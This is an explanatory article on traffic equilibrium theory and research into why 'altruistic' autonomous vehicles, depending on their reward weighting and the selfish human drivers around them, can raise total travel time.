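# Why altruistic autonomous vehicles can make traffic worse

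## How individual route choices create congestion

An altruistic autonomous vehicle is a self-driving car whose software takes other drivers' delays into account when choosing how to drive. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) rewarded the self-driving cars in a simulated town for lowering average travel time, but average travel time rose by about 7%.

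Drivers who each pick the quickest route for themselves waste time collectively. According to a theorem more than fifty years old, traffic would move as fast as the roads allow if every driver also counted the delay they cause to others. It is therefore surprising that altruistic autonomous vehicles can make traffic worse, but the theorem holds only under strict conditions.

### Delay functions and equilibrium

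Models of route choice start from a delay function, which gives the travel time on a road as a function of how much traffic uses it. The one most common in practice, according to Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

t(x) = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (x/u)⁴)

Here x is the traffic on the road, t₀ is the travel time when the road is empty, and u is the road's practical capacity. At capacity, a trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road. At twice capacity, it takes 3.4 times as long as on an empty road, because cars are queueing.

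Boyles and colleagues give an example in which 7,000 drivers travel between the same two places in one hour and can choose between two roads. Road 1 takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 cars an hour. Road 2 takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200. Whenever one road is quicker, some drivers switch to it and slow it down. The switching stops when both roads take 21 minutes, with 3,376 drivers on road 1 and 3,624 on road 2.

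This is a user equilibrium: a pattern of traffic in which no driver can shorten their own trip by changing route alone. In 1952 Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, set it beside a second pattern, the one with the lowest average journey time. He thought the first "quite a likely one in practice" and the second the most efficient. The second now goes by the name of system optimum, the pattern with the lowest possible total travel time, where total travel time is the sum of all drivers' travel times. (The number of drivers is fixed, so the lowest total and the lowest average are the same thing.)

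The system optimum puts about 4,130 of the 7,000 drivers on road 1, where the trip takes 22.3 minutes, and the rest on road 2, where it takes 14.3 minutes. The average trip falls from 21 minutes to about 19, or 9% less. Drivers choosing their own routes would not keep to this split, since anyone on road 1 could cut their trip by 8 minutes by switching.

The model simplifies traffic by assuming that drivers know the travel times, that traffic stays steady over the period studied, and that cars behave like a fluid, so adding or removing one driver has no measurable effect. The first assumption is acceptable for commuters at rush hour. The other two are made for convenience, and traffic simulators that move individual cars through junctions drop both.

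### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration of the gap goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers choose between two roads. Road 1 takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. Road 2 always takes 1 hour, however many drivers use it.

Road 1 can never take more than an hour, and it takes less whenever anybody is on road 2. Selfish drivers therefore all end up on road 1, where the trip takes 1 hour and total travel time is 1. Now let a fraction x use road 1 while the others take road 2. Total travel time is

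x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers now get there in 30 minutes, and the other half need an hour, as they did before. Nobody has lost anything. But each driver on road 2 has a half-hour road available and a selfish reason to take it, and as they drift back the saving disappears.

### Marginal cost, and why altruism looks like the answer

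Selfish drivers lose that quarter of the total because they ignore part of what their trip costs. A driver who joins a road carrying traffic x spends t(x) on the road. Their presence also lengthens everyone else's trip by the slope of the delay function, t′(x), and x other drivers feel it. Adding the two parts gives the marginal cost:

marginal cost = t(x) + x × t′(x)

The same expression is the derivative of x × t(x), the road's contribution to total travel time. Marginal cost is thus the rate at which total travel time grows as traffic joins the road.

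On Pigou's road 1 the marginal cost is x + x × 1 = 2x, and on road 2 it is 1. When everyone takes road 1, each driver there adds 2 to the total cost but would add only 1 on road 2. The two marginal costs are equal at x = 1/2, the system optimum. In the case with 7,000 drivers, both roads take 21 minutes at user equilibrium, so a driver sees no difference between them and has no reason to prefer either. But one more car adds about 4 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time on road 1, and about 44 minutes on road 2.

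A marginal-cost altruist is a driver who chooses the route with the lowest marginal cost, counting their own time and others' equally. Suppose that every driver is one. They stop switching once no route in use has a higher marginal cost than some other route they could take (a route's marginal cost being the sum over its roads). Take any such pattern and move a sliver of traffic, ε, from route P to route Q. Total travel time changes by about

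ε × (marginal cost of Q − marginal cost of P),

which cannot be negative, or the drivers on P would already have left. So no small rerouting lowers the total. One more condition finishes the argument: on every road, marginal cost must never fall as traffic grows. Total travel time is then a convex function, shaped like a bowl, and a point that no small step improves is the bottom of the bowl. The drivers have reached the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give the result in this form and credit it to earlier work by Beckmann and colleagues and by Dafermos and Sparrow. The Bureau of Public Roads formula meets the condition, as does any polynomial without negative coefficients.

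The argument does not depend on the layout of the roads. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) therefore treats marginal cost as the obvious thing to build into a vehicle, since it is in a sense the unique best choice for a planner who could design every driver's costs. Economists have long proposed to reach the same end with tolls that charge each driver for the extra travel time they impose on others, x × t′(x). With self-driving cars, a designer could write this term into the software instead. But this reasoning assumes that the planner controls every driver's costs. The paper also studies what happens when only some drivers are altruists, using a perversity index, which is the worst-case ratio of total travel time with some altruists present to total travel time if everyone were selfish.

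Travel times on real streets do not follow a simple formula that can be differentiated, so Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use simulation to calculate how much a vehicle delays others. They simulate a day of traffic, remove one vehicle, rerun the day with everyone else's route and departure time unchanged, and add up the differences in the other drivers' travel times. They call this sum the marginal cost and count the vehicle's own travel time separately. The method needs one extra simulation per vehicle per day, or four million for 400 vehicles training over 10,000 days.

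### How much selfish routing can cost

The price of anarchy, a term coined by Christos Papadimitriou, is the worst-case ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to total travel time at the system optimum. In Pigou's example, the ratio is 1 / (3/4), or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that with linear delay functions (t = a + bx, where a and b are nonnegative), the ratio never exceeds 4/3, regardless of the network's size, layout or traffic volume.

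A later proof, which Boyles and colleagues reproduce, takes only a few lines. Let x be the traffic on each road at user equilibrium and y the traffic at the system optimum. At equilibrium everyone is on a quickest route. If the travel times t(x) were frozen, then, moving drivers to the pattern y could not save any time:

Σ t(x)·x ≤ Σ t(x)·y = Σ t(y)·y + Σ (t(x) − t(y))·y

The left side is total travel time at equilibrium, and the first sum after the equals sign is total travel time at the optimum. In the last sum, each road contributes b(x − y)y. For a given x, this is largest when y is half of x. It then equals bx²/4, which is at most a quarter of t(x)·x. The equilibrium total therefore exceeds the optimal total by at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

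The worst-case ratio is higher for steeper delay functions. It is about 1.63 for quadratic functions, 1.90 for cubic ones and 2.15 for fourth-degree ones such as the Bureau of Public Roads formula. If travel time approaches infinity as a road fills, the ratio has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and ordinary cities are far from them. Boyles and colleagues put the usual gap between user equilibrium and system optimum at a few percent, citing analyses of networks for Istanbul and Chicago. In a large city, a few percent of driving time is still many hours. But Hill and Brown (2024) note in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that the price of anarchy limits what even perfect central control of routes could gain. The possible gain from altruistic routing in a typical city is therefore modest, and smaller than the 7% loss in the simulated town.

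Drivers can recover some of the time lost at user equilibrium with only a small sacrifice each. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) considers ten copies of Pigou's two roads in a row, so that drivers make the same choice ten times. If each driver takes the slow road just once, and drivers spread themselves evenly over the ten places, every trip is 9% shorter than at user equilibrium. Each driver's route is then only about 1% slower than the fastest one available.

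### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, selfish drivers fail to use a road that would help. Adding a road that seems useful can also slow them down. The mathematician Dietrich Braess found this effect in 1968, and Roughgarden and Tardos give an example with convenient numbers.

Drivers travel from a start to a destination by either of two routes. The upper route begins with a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, and ends with a road that always takes 1 hour. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours, which is also the lowest possible average.

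Now the city builds a link between the two midpoints that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the first x road, cross over, and finish on the second x road. Neither x road can take more than an hour, so this route is never slower than the old ones, and every selfish driver ends up on it. Each x road then carries all the traffic and takes an hour. Every trip lasts 2 hours, a third longer than before the link, and switching back to an old route does not help, because it also takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

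If every driver were a marginal-cost altruist, adding the link would not lengthen trips. When drivers split evenly between the old routes, each old route has a marginal cost of 2 × 1/2 + 1 = 2. The route over the link also has a marginal cost of 2 × 1/2 + 0 + 2 × 1/2 = 2. No driver has a reason to switch, so trips still take 3/2 hours.

Whether a network can produce the paradox depends on its shape. A series-parallel network can be built entirely by joining roads end to end or side by side. Braess's network is not series-parallel, because the link runs across from one route to the other. Cheng and Jiang cite a theorem of Milchtaich's that a network of two-way roads between one start and one destination can produce the paradox exactly when it is not series-parallel. Hill and Brown note that even a series-parallel network can mimic the paradox if drivers may use only some of the routes through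 it. They call a network "Braess-resistant" when every possible route is open to somebody, and results about partly altruistic traffic depend on that property.

### Vehicles that learn their routes

So far, this section has assumed that drivers reach an equilibrium. But simulated self-driving cars have to find their routes by trial and error. Many researchers train them with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software improves its choices by acting and receiving a score.

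The agent, or learner, is a single vehicle. On each simulated day it receives some information, such as which routes earlier cars have taken, and picks an action, which here is one of a few fixed routes. The simulator then moves all the traffic, and the vehicle receives a reward, a number computed from the day's travel times. A selfish vehicle's reward is the negative of its own travel time. Designers can make the vehicle altruistic by changing how the reward is computed, without changing the learning method. The vehicle's policy is its rule for choosing a route based on the information it receives, and training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

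Akman and colleagues use a method called deep Q-learning. Each vehicle has its own small neural network, which estimates how good each route will be. After a trip, training moves the estimate slightly towards the result. The study's simulated human drivers learn in a similar way, but they use a weighted average in which the latest trip counts for one fifth. A driver who expects 20 minutes and needs 25 will expect 21 the next time.

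A vehicle that always took the route with the best estimate might never discover that another route is better, so it must explore by sometimes choosing at random. In Akman and colleagues' set-up, the chance of a random choice starts at 99% and shrinks by 0.2% of its value each day. After 1,000 days of training, it is still about 13%.

This works well enough for one learner in otherwise steady traffic, because each route's average result settles down and the estimates settle with it. With hundreds of learners, each vehicle is part of the others' traffic. Suppose a vehicle tries Pigou's road 1 on a day when 40% of drivers use it. The trip takes 0.4 hours, so the vehicle rates the road highly. A week later, 90% of drivers use the road and the same trip takes 0.9 hours, because the other vehicles have been exploring and revising their policies. Human drivers add to the difficulty. *RouteRL* (2025),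 which introduces software for experiments of this kind, describes them as varied, imperfectly rational and not fully predictable. They also adapt to what the vehicles do. Psarou and colleagues freeze the human drivers' habits while the vehicles train, which removes one source of change, but each vehicle still has to learn while the others change their policies.

The theorem about marginal-cost altruists applies to the traffic pattern in which no vehicle is still switching routes. It doesn't guarantee that vehicles will reach that pattern when they are all learning at once and each one's evidence about a route depends on which routes the others tried that day.

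## What it means for a vehicle to be altruistic

A marginal-cost altruist counts a minute of its own time the same as a minute of anyone else's. Researchers also call vehicles "altruistic" if they weigh the two differently, including some that ignore their own delay. The theorem about marginal-cost altruists does not cover those vehicles, which can make traffic slower than selfish drivers would.

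### Three objectives on two roads

Consider two roads between the same two places. Road 1 takes x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. Road 2 always takes 1.5 minutes. With the number of drivers scaled to 1, total travel time is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1.5 = x² − 1.5x + 1.5

Selfish drivers all take road 1, because it never takes more than a minute. The total is 1.

Marginal-cost altruists compare a marginal cost of 2x on road 1, where x is the fraction of vehicles using it, with 1.5 on road 2. They stop switching when the two are equal, at x = 0.75. Three quarters of them then take road 1 and arrive in 0.75 minutes, while the rest take road 2 and need 1.5 minutes. The total travel time is 0.9375, the lowest possible.

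Now suppose every driver has an others-only objective, which counts the delay they cause other drivers but not their own. A driver on road 1 adds x minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time, while a driver on road 2 adds none. Road 2 therefore looks better as long as anybody is on road 1, and everyone ends up on road 2. The total is 1.5, which is 50% more than with selfish drivers and 60% more than the optimum. Any one driver could switch to the empty road 1 and arrive almost at once without delaying anybody, but has no reason to, because the objective ignores the driver's own time.

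Putting others first differs from minimising total delay, because the total includes the altruist's own delay. In this example, the total consists entirely of such delay. Each driver on road 2 spends 1.5 minutes that no other driver caused, so those minutes are not part of any driver's objective.

Drivers can also care about both their own time, with a weight of 1, and the delay they cause others, with a weight of β. They then count road 1 as x + βx and road 2 as 1.5. Everyone still prefers road 1 until β passes 0.5. At β = 1 the drivers reach the optimum. At β = 2 they split evenly between the roads, and the total travel time is 1, the same as for selfish drivers. With any higher weight they do worse than selfish drivers, even though they still care about their own time.

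### The formulas in use

Many definitions of altruism in the literature amount to a choice of β, written in different ways.

In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) study autonomous vehicles that aim to minimise everyone's total travel time. Total travel time is a property of the whole network, but a vehicle choosing between routes needs a cost for each route. Yi and Wei prove that, in traffic that mixes autonomous vehicles and human drivers, such a vehicle chooses exactly as if each route cost its marginal cost (β = 1). Akman and colleagues use "altruistic" to mean minimising everyone's average travel time, which is equivalent to minimising the total.

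Another common form mixes a player's own cost with the total. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, define the cost that a player perceives as

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

with α between 0 and 1. The total already contains the player's own cost, so own cost keeps its full weight at every α, and the other players' costs get a weight of α. In other words, α is β with a ceiling of 1. Chen and colleagues compare this with an earlier formula by Caragiannis and colleagues, which gives own cost a weight of 1 − ξ and everyone else's cost a weight of ξ. The two agree up to ξ = 1/2, where a player counts all costs equally. Beyond that point Caragiannis's players care more about others than about themselves, and at ξ = 1 they have an others-only objective. Chen and colleagues leave out this upper half deliberately. They take altruism to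 mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself.

Other work treats the weight as a dial. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) uses configurable weights to set how altruistic its vehicles are. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* (2021) asks whether a higher weight on the social cost always means higher welfare at equilibrium. The learning vehicles of Psarou and colleagues have the plainest version, a reward of

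−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

A mix of a vehicle's own travel time and the average travel time can be much more selfish than it looks. Suppose a designer gives half the weight to the vehicle's own time and half to the average over all 1,000 vehicles on the road. Adding a minute to one vehicle's trip raises that average by only a thousandth of a minute, so a minute of the vehicle's own time counts 1,001 times as much as a minute of any other vehicle's, and β is about 0.001. Akman and colleagues call such a half-and-half mix "social". On the two roads above, drivers with this mix would behave exactly like selfish ones.

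Robotics researchers often express the weight as an angle. Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how a person would divide rewards between themselves and somebody else, and Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to cars that merge and turn across traffic. With an angle φ, a driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

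A driver at 0° is egoistic. At 45° both drivers' rewards count equally, which Schwarting and colleagues call prosocial, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts, which they call altruistic. A competitive driver, at −45°, tries to do better than the other driver. Psychological studies they cite put about 40% of people near the egoistic setting and about 50% near the prosocial one. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, so β is the tangent of φ. On the two roads, the benefit of altruism disappears at about 63°.

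The angle does not specify what the rewards contain or who the others are. In driving experiments, rewards can include comfort, progress and distance to other cars as well as delay. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) add a second angle that divides a vehicle's concern for others between cooperation, which is concern for other autonomous vehicles, and sympathy, which is concern for human drivers.

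A vehicle with cooperation but no sympathy resembles one that minimises the average travel time of its own fleet. It will take a slower road to save time for other cars in its fleet, but not for cars outside it. If the fleet includes every car, minimising its average travel time gives the system optimum.

*Altruistic Autonomy* (2018), by Bıyık and colleagues, defines a vehicle's altruism as the largest multiple of the quickest route's travel time that the vehicle will accept. This definition does not weigh anyone's delay. In the two-road example, the optimum requires a quarter of the drivers to spend twice as long as the others, so those drivers need a limit of at least 2. The limit does not determine which of the acceptable routes a vehicle should take, and taking a slow route at random does not help anyone.

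### Fleets with different goals

In *Social impact of CAVs* (connected and autonomous vehicles), Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) compared several of these goals in one setting. They simulated 1,000 drivers who cross a bottleneck by one of two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars, while Route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. Each route's travel time is its empty time multiplied by 1 + (traffic/capacity)². This function has the same form as the Bureau of Public Roads formula but is steeper at low traffic.

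For 200 days all the drivers are human and learn from their own trips. Then a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of them. Each day the fleet's operator knows how many human drivers will take each route, and splits the fleet to minimise

(fleet weight × the fleet's total travel time) + (human weight × the human drivers' total travel time)

A selfish fleet has weights of 1 and 0, a social fleet 1 and 1, and an altruistic fleet 0 and 1. A malicious fleet, with 0 and −1, tries to slow human drivers down. A disruptive fleet, with 1 and −9, does the same but also gives some weight to its own time. "Altruistic" here means that the vehicles give no weight to their own time or the rest of the fleet's.

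If human drivers always take the quicker route, the formulas can be solved directly. Before the fleet arrives, about 755 drivers use route A and every trip takes 16.4 minutes. The lowest possible average trip time is 14.8 minutes, with about 597 drivers on A.

With a fleet of 400, the altruistic and social goals lead to the same traffic. Under either goal, the whole fleet takes route B and leaves A to the 600 human drivers, who now need 12.2 minutes, while the fleet needs 18.8. The average is 14.8 minutes, practically the optimum. Ignoring the fleet's own time does no harm at this size, because the average is lowest with about 400 cars on route B anyway.

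With a fleet of 800 the goals come apart:

| Fleet's goal | Human drivers (minutes) | Fleet (minutes) | Average over everyone (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
| Selfish | 13.1 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Social | 12.1 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Altruistic | 5.8 | 30.0 | 25.2 |

The altruistic fleet sends all 800 of its cars down route B, because any car it put on route A would slow a human driver. The 200 human drivers have a nearly empty road while the fleet sits in a jam. The selfish fleet is far better for the city. Its cars make up most of the traffic, so to save its own time it has to keep them from queueing behind one another, which brings traffic close to the optimum.

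The simulated human drivers are less exact. They have fixed personal preferences for one route or the other, and they choose at random on a tenth of days. Jamróz and colleagues nevertheless found the same pattern in the simulations. Social and altruistic fleets lengthened their own trips and shortened those of human drivers, except that very large social fleets shortened both. The time that altruistic fleets lost rose steeply as they grew, and large ones moved the whole system away from the optimum. Small selfish fleets shortened their own trips and lengthened those of human drivers. Once selfish fleets passed about 25% of traffic, both groups had shorter trips, and human drivers saved more time. Large malicious and disruptive fleets set off oscillations that lengthened everyone's trips, including their own.

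These results are for two routes and an operator who knows each day's human traffic perfectly, so the 25% threshold is not a forecast for any city. The ranking of the goals is more robust because it follows from which delays each formula counts.

### From stated objective to realised outcome

The word "altruistic" can describe a vehicle's stated objective (what its designers say it is for), its reward formula (which turns that aim into a number), its learned behaviour (the routes it takes after training), or its realised outcome (what happens to travel times once it drives among others). A vehicle may be altruistic in one of these senses but not in another.

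To turn a stated objective into a formula, designers have to decide whose time counts, how much and over what period. The period alone can make a large difference. Jamróz and colleagues' formula covers a single day. Suppose the altruistic fleet of 800 vehicles happens to start on route A. The 200 human drivers find that A takes 17.8 minutes and B takes 15.9, so they settle on B. Moving part of the fleet to B would slow them down that same day, so the fleet stays on A. If the whole fleet moved to B anyway and the human drivers had time to notice and switch to A, their trips would drop to 5.8 minutes. The fleet never makes that move because the formula leaves out the time human drivers would save on later days.

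One term in a reward formula can also outweigh the rest. Toghi and colleagues reward their vehicles for speed, smooth driving and the progress of others, and add a bonus when a waiting car merges successfully. They report that the bonus has an effect about ten times larger than the other terms, so in practice the formula mostly rewards getting one car onto the highway.

A vehicle with a flawless altruistic reward may also learn a bad route. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that standard learning algorithms often miss the best policy or need very long training, even in trivial cases.

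In later experiments by Psarou and colleagues on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany, the best weight was far smaller than β = 1, which should give the lowest total travel time according to the marginal-cost argument when human drivers' habits are frozen. With 40% of the vehicles autonomous, selfish vehicles shortened the average trip by 0.5% compared with all-human traffic, and vehicles with β = 0.1 shortened it by 0.9%. At β = 0.2 the improvement shrank to about 0.4%, because the autonomous vehicles lost more than human drivers gained from the higher weight. These differences are small, and results varied by about 0.4 percentage points between the three repetitions, but heavy weights also worsened the total in Provins, the second network in the study. The vehicles may have failed to learn what the formula rewarded, or the simulated streets, with their junctions and queues, may lack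 the smooth convex delays that the theorem requires. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Even vehicles that have learned their objective perfectly can produce a bad outcome, because each controls only its own route while travel times depend on everyone's. In the two-road example, every others-only driver follows its objective exactly, yet every trip takes 50% longer than it would if all the drivers were selfish.

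Inferring a fleet's behaviour from traffic is also hard. Suppose a city knows a fleet's size and goal and counts the total traffic on each route. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, Jamróz and Kucharski (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, the city can work out where the fleet's cars are if the fleet gives its own time more weight than human drivers' time. For altruistic and social fleets, this may be impossible. For example, a city might count 30, 30 and 40 cars on three separate routes and know that 30 of them belong to an altruistic fleet. The fleet could be on either the first or the second route, with human drivers on the other two, and the counts would be the same.

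### Is the others-only objective a straw man?

It is fair to object that nobody would buy a car that treats its passengers' time as worthless. On this view, the others-only objective is a caricature, and its failure on the two roads tells us nothing about the altruism that traffic researchers have in mind. The definitions in their papers support the objection only in part:

| Study | What a fully altruistic vehicle or player counts | Weight on its own time or reward |
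|---|---|---|
| Yi and Wei | Everyone's total travel time | Same as others' |
| Chen and colleagues | The total cost to all players | Same as others' |
| Akman and colleagues | Everyone's average travel time | Same as others' |
| Jamróz and colleagues | Human drivers' travel time | None |
| Jamróz and Kucharski | Human drivers' travel time | None |
| Schwarting and colleagues | The other driver's reward | None |

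The others-only objective is one of the standard meanings of "altruistic." Akman and Jamróz worked on both studies cited here under their names, yet the word refers to everyone's time in one and human drivers' time in the other. Readers therefore need to check the formula before applying a finding about "altruistic vehicles" from one paper to another.

Researchers do not recommend building purely altruistic vehicles. Schwarting and colleagues suggest the prosocial setting for a cooperative car. Jamróz and colleagues compare five fleet goals, including altruism, and call the altruistic strategy "very inefficient and inequitable". Toghi and colleagues trained vehicles at a range of angles from egoistic to altruistic, and an angle somewhere between the two gave the fewest crashes and failed merges.

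But a designer could choose an others-only objective by accident. Psarou and colleagues use "marginal cost" for a quantity that leaves out the vehicle's own travel time. A designer who used it as the whole reward would have built an others-only vehicle, while believing that economic theory guaranteed the best possible traffic. Raising β moves a vehicle gradually toward the same objective, as it did on the two roads.

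## Altruistic vehicles among selfish drivers

When altruistic autonomous vehicles share the roads with selfish human drivers, a vehicle can count everyone's time correctly, choose the best route by that count, and still raise total travel time, because the selfish drivers react to its choice. This could not happen if all drivers were equally altruistic. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* proves that, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, raising the altruism weight β that everyone shares to any value up to 1 never increases total travel time.

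Marginal cost measures the delay that would disappear if one vehicle left a road and everyone else stayed where they were. But when altruists leave a busy road and it becomes quicker, selfish drivers move in from other roads until it is no longer faster. The altruists are then stuck on a slow road, and their move may not have saved anyone any time.

### Three roads, one closed to the altruists

Hill and Brown give an example with three parallel roads and two units of traffic, one of autonomous vehicles and one of human drivers. Road 1 always takes 1 + d hours, road 2 takes xᵈ hours when it carries traffic x, and road 3 always takes 1 hour. Human drivers may use any road, but autonomous vehicles may not use road 3.

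When d = 1, road 1 takes 2 hours and road 2 takes x hours. If the autonomous vehicles are selfish, they all use road 2, the human drivers all use road 3, and everybody arrives in an hour. Total travel time is 2, and no other arrangement that respects the closure has a lower total.

If the autonomous vehicles are marginal-cost altruists, they are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, because road 2 carries one unit of traffic and so has a marginal cost of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as road 1. An altruist who switches to road 1 loses an hour, but the vehicles left on road 2 would save an hour in total, so the switch seems to leave total travel time unchanged. As altruists leave, however, the travel time on road 2 drops below an hour, and human drivers move over from road 3 until it returns to an hour. Road 2 is then as full as before, so the next altruist faces the same choice. Once every altruist has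 switched, all the human drivers are on road 2 and road 3 is empty.

The human drivers have switched routes, but their trip still takes an hour. The autonomous vehicles need 2 hours instead of 1, and total travel time has risen from 2 to 3. For general d, the marginal cost of road 2 is 1 + d, the altruists end up on a road that takes 1 + d hours, and the total is 2 + d. With d = 4, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the total triples from 2 to 6.

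The example depends on two ties. Altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, and human drivers are indifferent between roads 2 and 3. The original pattern is therefore still an equilibrium after the vehicles become altruistic, as is every pattern in between, so the total could be anything from 2 to 2 + d.

A small change to the roads removes the ties, but altruistic vehicles still increase total travel time. Let road 1 take 1.95 hours and road 3 take 1.05 hours, with d = 1. If everyone is selfish, every trip takes 1.05 hours and the total is 2.1. With altruistic vehicles, enough human drivers always choose road 2 that its marginal cost stays at 2 or more, so every altruistic vehicle strictly prefers road 1. Every human driver strictly prefers road 2, which takes an hour. This is the only equilibrium, and its total is 2.95, 40% more than with selfish vehicles. Each human driver's trip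 is 3 minutes shorter than in the selfish case, and each autonomous vehicle's trip is 54 minutes longer.

### Five roads with the same routes for everyone

In Hill and Brown's second example, altruists and selfish drivers may use the same routes. Drivers reach a midpoint by road 1 or road 2 and continue to the destination by road 3 or road 4. Road 5 goes directly from start to destination. Roads 1 and 4 take x hours, roads 2 and 3 take 1 hour each, and road 5 takes 3 hours. Drivers may not turn from road 2 onto road 3 at the midpoint.

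Two units of selfish drivers split evenly between the route over roads 1 and 3 and the route over roads 2 and 4. Every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours, and the total travel time of 4 is also the system optimum.

Suppose half the drivers become altruists. The route over roads 1 and 3 has a marginal cost of 2 + 1 = 3, and so does the route over roads 2 and 4. Road 5 also has a marginal cost of 3, so altruists are willing to take it. This frees space on roads 1 and 4, and selfish drivers can use both in a single trip. In the resulting equilibrium, all the selfish drivers take roads 1 and 4. Each road still carries one unit of traffic, so the selfish drivers still need 2 hours. The altruists need 3 hours, and the total travel time is 5.

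Each selfish driver now uses both of the roads that can clog, so one unit of drivers fills them as much as two units did before. Roads 2 and 3, where traffic never slows down, are empty.

This example also involves ties, but the harm occurs without them. If roads 2 and 3 take 1⅛ hours each, the total is 4.5 when everyone is selfish. When half the drivers are altruistic, it is still 5, and every driver has a strict preference. A smaller increase in the two roads' travel times also breaks the ties and leaves a larger gap between the totals.

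The example works only because drivers can't turn from road 2 onto road 3. If they could, that route would have a marginal cost of only 2, because neither road slows down as traffic grows. The altruists would take it, and the total would stay at 4. With the ban, the three routes through the midpoint match the three routes of Braess's network, even though the roads form a series-parallel network.

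### The perversity index

The perversity index measures how much altruists can worsen traffic. It is the worst-case ratio of total travel time with some altruists present to total travel time if everyone were selfish, with the same restrictions on drivers' routes. The index depends on the class of networks and on the altruists' share of traffic. An index of 1 means that altruists never raise total travel time on any network in the class.

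Brown calculated the index for series-parallel networks with convex delay functions. Let γ be the highest ratio of marginal cost to travel time on any road, and let m be the altruists' share of traffic or the selfish drivers' share, whichever is smaller. The index is

1 + (γ − 1) × m

For a polynomial of degree d with no negative coefficients, γ is at most d + 1, because the marginal cost of a term axⁱ is (i + 1)axⁱ. The index is then 1 + d × m, which peaks at 1 + d/2 when traffic is evenly split.

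| Degree of delay function | Price of anarchy, all drivers selfish | Perversity index, 10% altruists | Perversity index, 50% altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The formula is symmetric in the two groups, so a few selfish drivers among many altruists can cause as much harm as a few altruists among many selfish drivers. The risk therefore remains until adoption is nearly complete.

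The proof combines two upper limits. Scale the traffic to 1 and suppose that every trip takes T when everyone is selfish, so that the total is also T. Brown uses a result from Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*: on a series-parallel network, selfish drivers' trips never become longer when other drivers turn altruistic. Selfish trips therefore still take at most T. An altruist could still choose the route it would have taken if selfish. Brown bounds that route's travel time by T as well, so its marginal cost is at most γT. The altruist's actual route has a marginal cost no higher than this, and a trip never takes longer than its marginal cost. If altruists make up a share a of the traffic, the total is at most

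(1 − a) × T + a × γT = T × (1 + (γ − 1) × a)

The second limit depends on the selfish drivers' share. Because total travel time is convex, it rises from the all-selfish pattern to the mixed one by at most the sum, over all routes, of the change in traffic times the marginal cost in the mixed pattern. Altruists contribute at most zero to this sum, because they only use the routes with the lowest marginal cost open to them. Let T′ be the time a selfish trip takes in the mixed pattern. A selfish driver who changes routes leaves one with a marginal cost of at least T′ for one with a marginal cost of at most γT′, which adds at most (γ − 1)T′ to the sum. Since T′ is no more than T, total travel time in the mixed pattern is at most T × (1 + (γ − 1) × (1 − a)).

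The lower of the two limits applies, and it is highest at a = 1/2. Traffic can reach this maximum on Hill and Brown's three roads, since (2 + d)/2 = 1 + d/2.

Brown's title, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness*, refers to a comparison of two worst cases. With linear delay functions, the perversity index exceeds the price of anarchy when altruists make up between one third and two thirds of traffic. With fourth-degree functions, the range is about 29% to 71%. But the two worst cases occur on different networks. On many networks where selfish drivers do badly, including Pigou's two roads, altruists help or do no harm.

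An index of 3 also assumes extreme congestion. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, marginal cost is 3.8 times travel time on a road at twice its capacity, but only about 1.5 times on a road at capacity. If no road carries more than its capacity, the same argument limits the increase to about 26% at an even split.

### Conditions that rule out harm

Altruists are harmless on many simple networks. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues showed in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that altruists improve the worst case on parallel roads that everyone may use. Sekar and colleagues proved a similar result for drivers who overestimate congestion. If a road with traffic x has a true delay of ax + b, these drivers perceive it as r × ax + b. When r = 2, the perceived delay equals the marginal cost, 2ax + b, so they choose the same routes as marginal-cost altruists. Mixing these drivers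 with ordinary ones never raises total delay on networks made of pieces joined end to end, where every route through a piece includes at least one road that no other route uses.

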